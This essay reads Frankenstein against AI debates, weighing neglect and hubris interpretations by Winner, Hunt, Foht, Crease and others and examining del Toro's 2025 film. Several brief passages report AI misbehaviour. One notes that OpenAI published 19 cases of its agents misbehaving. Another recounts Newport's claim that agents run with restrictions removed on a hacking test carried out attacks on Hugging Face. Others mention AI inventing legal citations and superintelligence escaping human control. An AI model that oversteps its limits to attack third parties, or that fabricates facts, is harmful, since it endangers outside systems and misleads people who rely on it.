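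Guillermo del Toro's film of the novel reached Netflix in November 2025 and brought new comparisons with AI. Del Toro had encouraged them in an interview published by KPBS (2025), saying that he wanted Victor's arrogance to resemble that of "the tech bros" and that people should pause and consider where they are going. His film gives Victor a backer, a war profiteer called Harlander. In WBUR's *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?* (2025), the critic Scott Collura described Harlander as essentially a venture capitalist. His backing makes Victor's project more like an AI company than it is in the novel, and it gives Victor a partner much like Hamilton's Waldman.

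*Frankenstein Is Not Your AI Metaphor (At Least, Not Like That)* (Every, 2025) criticizes the film's slogan, "Only monsters play God", and argues that the interesting part comes after the creature opens his eyes, when the question is what Victor owes him. McKinney's *Thoughts on 'Frankenstein,' AI and the perils of our unfinished creation* (2025) also places the tragedy in Victor's abandonment of the creature. Winner also uses the phrase "unfinished creation", but nothing shows that McKinney took it from him.

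Other critics were less impressed by del Toro's film. Santiago Cortes, in *Guillermo del Toro's Stunted Techno-Sublime*, remarked that every century has its arrogant tech bros. *Monster of the Enlightenment*, in Liberties, described the film as evidence that modern Americans are incapable of engaging with Shelley's ideas.

Law professor Dov Greenbaum and biomedical data scientist Mark Gerstein made the most detailed proposal in *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?* (2025). They take the novel's lesson to be "don't walk away from what you create". They cite a California lawyer whom a court fined $10,000 for a brief in which AI had invented 21 of the 23 case citations. They expect such errors to continue because the systems learn to predict what sounds plausible and do not check whether it is true.

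Greenbaum and Gerstein propose regulating AI much as governments regulate medicines. Companies would have to document their training data, test systems for high-stakes uses before release, and watch for harm afterwards. A system that kept failing would come off the market until its makers had fixed it. They point to Vioxx, an arthritis drug that more than 80 million patients had taken before regulators found that it doubled the risk of heart attacks.

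Greenbaum and Gerstein say the choice between good and bad outcomes comes after creation, but two of their three requirements apply before release. The most important moment in their scheme is the decision to let the public use a system. Victor never makes such a decision, because the creature leaves on his own.

Their rules also come from drug regulation and owe little to Shelley. The investor James Cham, quoted in Willison (2024), had made a similar complaint about AI critics in general, saying that *Frankenstein* is a terrific book but did not help anyone make better policies for electricity. Readers can learn from the novel why makers should stay involved, but little about how to test or recall a product.

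### Owing something to the machine

Greenbaum and Gerstein are concerned about people whom AI might harm. The political scientist Eileen Hunt, who wrote *Artificial Life After Frankenstein*, also considers what people might owe to an AI. She reads the novel as a study of child abuse, in which neglect and cruelty make the creature's behaviour monstrous, and on WBUR in October 2025 she rejected the view that it is a tale against science. If intelligent machines are our children, she said, we must give them the environment they need to develop humanely. She credited Latour with the comparison and did not mention Winner in the programme.

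Latour was writing about technologies in general, including ones that nobody could wrong, but Hunt's argument depends on a machine being, in a line she quoted from the film, a someone and not a something. The creature is plainly someone, but the novel cannot show whether any AI system is. Hunt also cited Alan Turing's 1948 idea of training a machine as people raise a child. Turing was suggesting how to make a machine intelligent, and such training would not by itself give the machine any claim on its teachers.

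Winner touched on a similar question in 2017, when he discussed "Be Right Back", an episode of *Black Mirror*. A grieving woman buys an artificial copy of her dead partner, finds it unconvincing and ends up keeping it in the attic. She is a customer rather than the copy's maker, and Winner took her neglect of it to mean that ordinary people could repeat Victor's abandonment of his creature. He did not argue that real machines have feelings.

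### The second creature

Victor destroys the female companion because he fears that her descendants with the creature might threaten the human race. Hunt also compares this fear with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about superintelligence, in which AI grows so fast that people lose control of it. In the same programme the philosopher Christopher DiCarlo warned of systems that would keep improving themselves until they were far beyond human understanding.

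This use of the novel is in tension with the neglect reading. Writers who want better care for AI usually assume that companies will keep building it, and Greenbaum and Gerstein say that the question is no longer whether to build. Victor's fear, however, is a reason to stop, and he can act on it because the creature cannot make a companion without him. AI developers might not have such a convenient point to refuse, because software is easier to copy than a body.

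Hunt does not treat Victor as a model either. She calls his destruction of the second creature tyrannical and cruel, however good his intentions, and it leads to the killings that follow. He may be right to fear a second creature, but he still owes something to the first.

### Companies that stay

Literal abandonment does not describe the large AI companies well. A 2018 Guardian editorial pointed out that they keep maintaining and improving their systems, which makes it possible to keep up ethical pressure and hold people responsible. Some also disclose what goes wrong. Fortune reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. Victor, by contrast, told nobody about the creature, even while Justine was on trial for a murder he believed it had committed.

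A company can stay with its product and still be careless. In *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport called OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 negligent, after its experiments led to hacking attacks on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He wrote that the company had given agents dangerous features, removed restrictions and run them with poor barriers to do well on a hacking test. If he is right, the company was at fault for running the experiments recklessly. Publishing an account of the incident afterwards makes it easier to establish what happened, but does not excuse the recklessness.

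Winner's wider charge is harder to answer with monitoring and incident reports. He asked who decides what place a technology will have in people's lives, and warned that regulation might only put "a more elegant administrative facade" on existing practice. That may be too dismissive of rules like Greenbaum and Gerstein's, since a regulator who can withdraw a product has real power over it. But such a regulator acts on measured harm. Even if a company corrected its model every week, courts would still have to start checking whether the cases cited in a brief exist, a change no judge had asked for.

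## Whether the reading fits the novel

Winner complained that the filmmakers gave no sign of having read the novel, so it is fair to check his own summary against it. The summary takes up about five pages and uses the 1831 text, as printed in Penguin's 1968 collection *Three Gothic Novels*. Most of it is accurate, but he makes several slips and never mentions Justine or Clerval, two of the people who die because of the creature.

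### Winner's summary and Shelley's story

Some of Winner's slips make no difference to his reading. He calls the family in the cottage Swiss, but they are French exiles. He also puts more than two years between the night Victor flees the creature and their next meeting, but by the novel's dates the gap is about twenty-one months.

Winner's account of the following morning matters more. He has Victor go to a nearby town to tell an old friend his troubles. In the novel, Victor wanders the streets of Ingolstadt and happens to be where the coaches stop when his friend Clerval arrives from Switzerland. He tells Clerval nothing. Winner also says that Victor does not return to his laboratory, which may be literally true, but Victor does go back to his rooms that morning. He runs upstairs ahead of Clerval to see whether the creature is still there, finds nobody and claps his hands for joy. Victor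 therefore behaves worse than Winner says, because he hides the creature's existence from a friend who might have helped.

Winner also doesn't mention that Victor collapses that day with a fever that lasts for several months, during which he could not have looked for the creature. But after he recovers in the spring, Victor spends more than a year in Ingolstadt, studying Persian, Arabic and Sanskrit with Clerval and taking a fortnight's walking holiday, and he never searches for the creature. That healthy, pleasant year is better evidence of neglect than the night of panic that Winner dwells on.

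Winner's worst slip is to say that the creature "unintentionally" caused the death of Victor's brother William. In the novel, the creature seizes William, hoping to bring him up as a companion. The boy struggles and says that his father is M. Frankenstein, and the creature replies that the boy belongs to his enemy and will be his first victim. He then grips the boy's throat "to silence him", and William dies. That wording gives Winner some support, but the creature has just said he will kill the boy, and he exults when William is dead.

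Next the creature finds Justine asleep in a barn and hides a portrait he has taken from William in her dress. He reasons that she would never smile at him, so she can take the punishment. Winner leaves out both this and the murder of Clerval, which makes the creature look more innocent. But leaving out Justine's story also makes Victor look better, because he is certain who killed William and keeps quiet at her trial for fear that people will think him mad. Justine is the novel's clearest case of a bystander who suffers because the maker stays silent, and including her would have supported Winner's argument well.

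Winner also does not mention the creature's good deeds. The creature stops taking the cottagers' food once he sees that they are going hungry, and he gathers firewood for them at night. Later he pulls a drowning girl from a river, and a man who sees them together shoots him. Winner's omissions do not all favour one side. He changes a fact to the creature's advantage only once, with the word "unintentionally".

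### What frightened Victor

Winner thinks that Victor ran from his own success more than from the creature's looks. Much in the novel counts against this. Victor describes the yellow skin, watery eyes and black lips, and says that no mortal could bear the sight of that face. Almost everyone else who sees the creature reacts the same way. A shepherd runs out of his hut, villagers throw stones, and Walton, the explorer, shuts his eyes. Only old De Lacey, the father of the family in the cottage, talks to him kindly, and De Lacey is blind. Even the creature is terrified when he first sees himself in a pool.

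Still, Winner's reading has some basis in the novel. Victor says that he had already found the unfinished body ugly, and that it became unbearable only when it moved. The difference was that he had now succeeded. Shelley came close to saying this herself in the *Author's Introduction* to the 1831 edition, where she described the vision from which the story grew. "His success would terrify the artist," she wrote, and he would rush away from his work. Winner does not quote the line, although it is the best support for his reading.

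The sentence before it is a problem for him, because Shelley writes there that any human attempt "to mock the stupendous mechanism of the Creator" would be frightful, which is very nearly the hubris reading. The literary scholar Hageman (2013), in *Dismembering the Cautionary Cliché*, points out that "mock" can mean to imitate or build a model as well as to ridicule, and that Shelley goes on to explain the terror without mentioning God again. This is ingenious, but it is hard to read "Creator" there without thinking of trespass. Shelley was also writing fifteen years after the vision, so the introduction is better evidence of how she saw the story in 1831 than of what she meant in 1818.

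### Whether care would have been enough

The creature blames his crimes on the way people have treated him, and the order of events supports him. He does no harm until Felix, De Lacey's son, beats him with a stick. That night he declares war on the human species, but the next day he calms down and decides to approach De Lacey again. He burns the cottage only after the family has left for good. Even then he rescues a drowning girl, and he kills nobody until after her companion shoots him. He tells this story while asking Victor for a favour, which is a reason to be cautious about it. But Victor repeats the story to Walton and corrects Walton's notes, when he hates the creature and has no reason to improve his case.

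Victor acknowledges his duties as a maker in other passages besides the one Winner quotes. When the creature asks for a companion, Victor wonders whether he owes him whatever happiness he can give. On his deathbed he says again that he had a duty to ensure the creature's happiness and well-being as far as he could. The comparison with a parent also comes from Shelley. Victor already thinks of himself as a father while he is still at work, but he considers only what his creatures will owe him. He imagines a new species that will bless him, and thinks that no father could deserve his child's gratitude so completely.

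Even a better father might not have been able to save the creature. Strangers recoil from him whatever Victor does. The creature picks William because he thinks a small child is too young to have learned prejudice, but William screams that he is an ogre. By the time he asks for a companion, the creature himself says that the human senses are an "insurmountable" barrier between him and other people.

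One scene suggests that people might have accepted the creature if he had been introduced to them gradually. De Lacey, who is blind, offers to help him win over the friends who are prejudiced against him, but De Lacey's children come home and his son attacks the creature. The creature later decides that he was too hasty and should have let the old man get to know him before he met the children. His maker could have arranged introductions of that kind, and this is roughly what Winner means when he complains that the creature had no introduction to the world. Nobody in the novel tries it, so we can't know whether it would have worked.

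The neglect reading also doesn't require people in general to accept the creature. The creature tells Victor that if one being were kind to him, he would make peace with the whole human race for that one's sake, and Victor could have been that being. But when Victor tries to sympathize with him in the Alps, the sight of him sickens Victor. Victor knows by then what he owes the creature and still cannot feel sympathy, which suggests that a sense of duty may not be enough.

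Victor's last speech raises a different objection. He says he has examined his past conduct and does not find it blamable. He argues that he had a duty to the creature, but that his duty to his own species came first because more happiness and misery depended on it. If he is right, the neglect reading is based on the wrong duty. However, he uses this ranking to defend his refusal to make a second creature. He does not defend leaving the first, which did humanity no good. The two duties conflicted only because he had neglected the creature for so long.

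The creature also blames people other than Victor, including himself. In his last speech he asks Walton why he doesn't hate Felix, or the man who shot him, when all humankind had sinned against him. He then calls himself a wretch who has murdered the helpless. Victor's neglect is the main cause of the disaster, but other people added to it, and the creature made choices of his own.

### Critics who reject the warning

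Beyond his point about "mock", Hageman thinks the novel cannot serve as a warning against science at all, because each passage that looks like a warning undermines itself. He criticises the popular cliché in both its religious form, that only God may create life, and its secular form, that people's inventions will destroy them. He also criticises scholars who repeat it, such as Anne Mellor, who called Victor the embodiment of hubris.

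Victor traces his ruin to reading Cornelius Agrippa, a Renaissance writer on magic. Hageman notes that Victor blames his father for failing to explain that the book's science was out of date, and not the book itself, so the episode is less of a warning about dangerous books than it sounds. On his deathbed, Victor tells Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, but at once takes it back, since another may succeed where he failed. Hageman also argues that if Shelley had wanted to steer people away from science, she should not have published the story. This is less convincing, because the same argument would rule out publishing any warning.

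Marilyn Butler made a similar complaint in her 1993 essay "Frankenstein and Radical Science". In the passage Hageman quotes, she says people take the name Frankenstein as an order not to usurp God's role or get "too clever with technology". Hageman admires her for returning to the debates of Shelley's time about electricity, magnetism and evolution.

Little of this applies to Winner, whom Hageman does not mention. Both warnings Butler describes are about making things, whereas Winner's is about what the maker does afterward, and he was as tired of the film version as Butler and Hageman were. But one of Hageman's objections does apply to him. Winner calls the novel the closest thing we have to "a definitive modern parable" about technology, and a parable has a lesson, while Hageman thinks the novel is too ambiguous to teach one.

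Hageman draws his evidence mainly from the prefaces, Walton's letters and Victor's education, which concern whether to pursue knowledge. The passages about what a maker owes are much more consistent. Victor immediately takes back his advice about ambition, but he never withdraws his admission that he owed the creature happiness, saying only that something else mattered more. Hageman's evidence is therefore a serious problem for the hubris reading but a much smaller one for the neglect reading.

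### Pride as a cause of neglect

Brendan Foht defends the hubris reading in an essay for The New Atlantis. He says the scientists and ethicists who have the most to learn from the novel have ignored its moral teaching or reversed it. He names Latour, who had set hubris aside. Foht agrees with Latour that Victor should have loved and provided for the creature, but he thinks hubris prevented Victor from doing so, because it makes "ordinary, parental responsibility impossible".

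Foht argues that Victor is so intent on founding a species and saving mankind that he treats the body on the table as raw material. When it wakes, Victor is disgusted by the creature, but Foht thinks he should have been disgusted by what he had done. Later Victor destroys the female to protect the human race, and again an abstraction matters more to him than the person in front of him. Foht thinks Victor may have been right to refuse to make the creature a companion, but for the wrong reason.

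Foht sees the same fault in embryo research. Some techniques for preventing inherited disease combine one woman's chromosomes with another woman's egg, which supplies a small amount of DNA. Only mothers pass on this DNA, so one proposal was to destroy the female embryos to keep the change from reaching later generations. Foht sees this as killing girls for the sake of "the human germline". He also criticises David Guston, an editor of the 2017 edition for engineers, who compared Victor unfavourably with Rabbi Loew. In Jewish legend the rabbi made an artificial man, the golem, and could switch it off. Foht replies that a kill switch is reasonable for an engine but does not make anyone a better father.

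Foht is arguing with Latour and with bioethicists, and he does not mention Winner, who had himself accused Victor of a thirst for power. But Foht's distinction between control and care does apply to Winner, whose last chapter describes technology as both uncared for and "not fully in our control", as if these were much the same complaint. They may be for a power network, but not for the creature, since Victor could have kept him under perfect control in a locked room and still have wronged him. The embryo example persuades only readers who already believe that an embryo is a person, but readers can see that the creature is a person without holding that belief.

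Readers can use Walton, who is also ambitious, to test whether ambition makes care impossible. He wants glory, and says he would rather die than go home without it. But when ice traps his ship, he is troubled that his "mad schemes" have put his men in danger. The sailors send a deputation to demand that he turn south if the ice breaks, and he agrees, complaining bitterly. Victor, who can barely stand, makes a speech urging the sailors to go on.

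Walton's ambition was similar to Victor's, but his crew could refuse to follow him. Victor worked alone at the top of a house and told nobody. Foht himself stresses this isolation, and it may explain Victor's neglect of the creature better than pride does.

### The creature as refugee

*Franken-physics*, a column in the magazine Physics World, disputes the parental moral on different grounds (Crease, 2016). Crease says that an attentive reading "wrecks" the idea that Victor was simply a bad parent, along with theories that blame a defective creature, Victor's inner demons or his disregard for nature. He attributes the parental version to Latour and does not mention Winner. In his view, the creature is an extreme refugee who arrives in a country without having chosen to, cannot fit in, and meets people who reject and vilify him.

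Crease relies on the creature's statement that he was good until misery made him a fiend, and explains the misery as rejection by humans. But Latour quoted the same statement in support of his own reading, and it supports that reading at least as well. Victor was the first human to reject the creature. The creature is also speaking to Victor, and in the next sentence he asks Victor to make him happy. The refugee comparison adds the strangers who also reject the creature, whom Latour's version tends to leave out, but it does not reduce Victor's fault.

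Crease has a better point about where Victor's ambition came from. Victor's professors shared it, and the science of the day made the experiment look plausible. Crease compares him to bank employees whose managers tell them to behave ethically while every incentive encourages the opposite. Crease is alarmed that nothing in the system broke down. He is therefore doubtful about a 2014 article in which two scholars imagined Victor submitting his plans to a review board for research on human subjects. They thought this might have averted the tragedy by making Victor consider the consequences and his responsibilities to the creature.

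The climate at Ingolstadt helps to explain why Victor made the creature, but not why he ran away from it. No professor told him to, and none of them knew the creature existed. Crease's bank is much closer to the organisations in Winner's seventh chapter, where work is arranged so that a well-trained conscience does little good. Crease has found a good illustration of Winner's general argument, but also a weakness in Winner's use of the novel, in which one man is plainly at fault.

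### Birth, family and revolution

Other critics think technology is not the novel's main subject. Winner knew this. He remarks that elaborate psychosexual studies of the Shelleys and their circle had become fashionable, and concedes that there is "no doubt some truth" in them, since the book is full of conflicts between parents and children and of love mixed with death. His only answer is the correct point that Shelley was also interested in scientific invention.

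Winner could have conceded more to the readings he sets aside. In his summary, Victor flees to his bedroom, cannot sleep, and then sees the creature at the bed curtain. In the novel, Victor falls asleep before he sees the creature there. He dreams that he kisses Elizabeth, his future bride, and that she turns into his mother's corpse, and he wakes to find the creature looking at him. The dream is some of the best evidence for those other readings, and it comes in the middle of the scene on which Winner's own case depends.

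One of the essays he cites is Ellen Moers's "Female Gothic: The Monster's Mother" (1974), which treats the novel as a story about birth and the revulsion and guilt that can follow it. This is largely compatible with the neglect reading, since Moers explains why a new parent might run away and Winner is concerned with the consequences. The two readings differ on how much blame Victor deserves. A parent overcome by horror after a birth needs help, but Winner has little sympathy for Victor.

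Barbara Johnson's "My Monster/My Self" (1982) is harder to reconcile with the view that care would have solved the problem. She points out that Victor had devoted parents and the creature had none, yet both end up alone and wretched, chasing each other over the ice. Having good parents evidently did not teach Victor to be a good parent. Their care may still have made a difference, since the creature kills people and Victor does not.

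The political reading starts from Shelley's family. Her father, William Godwin, was a radical political theorist, and her mother, Mary Wollstonecraft, was an early feminist. Lee Sterrenburg argued in 1979 that the creature draws partly on conservative writers such as Edmund Burke, who had pictured the French Revolution as a monster. But Shelley lets her monster explain himself, and he argues in political terms, as a subject whose ruler has broken an agreement. He says he will be docile to his "natural lord and king" if Victor will also do his part, but Victor at first tells him to go away.
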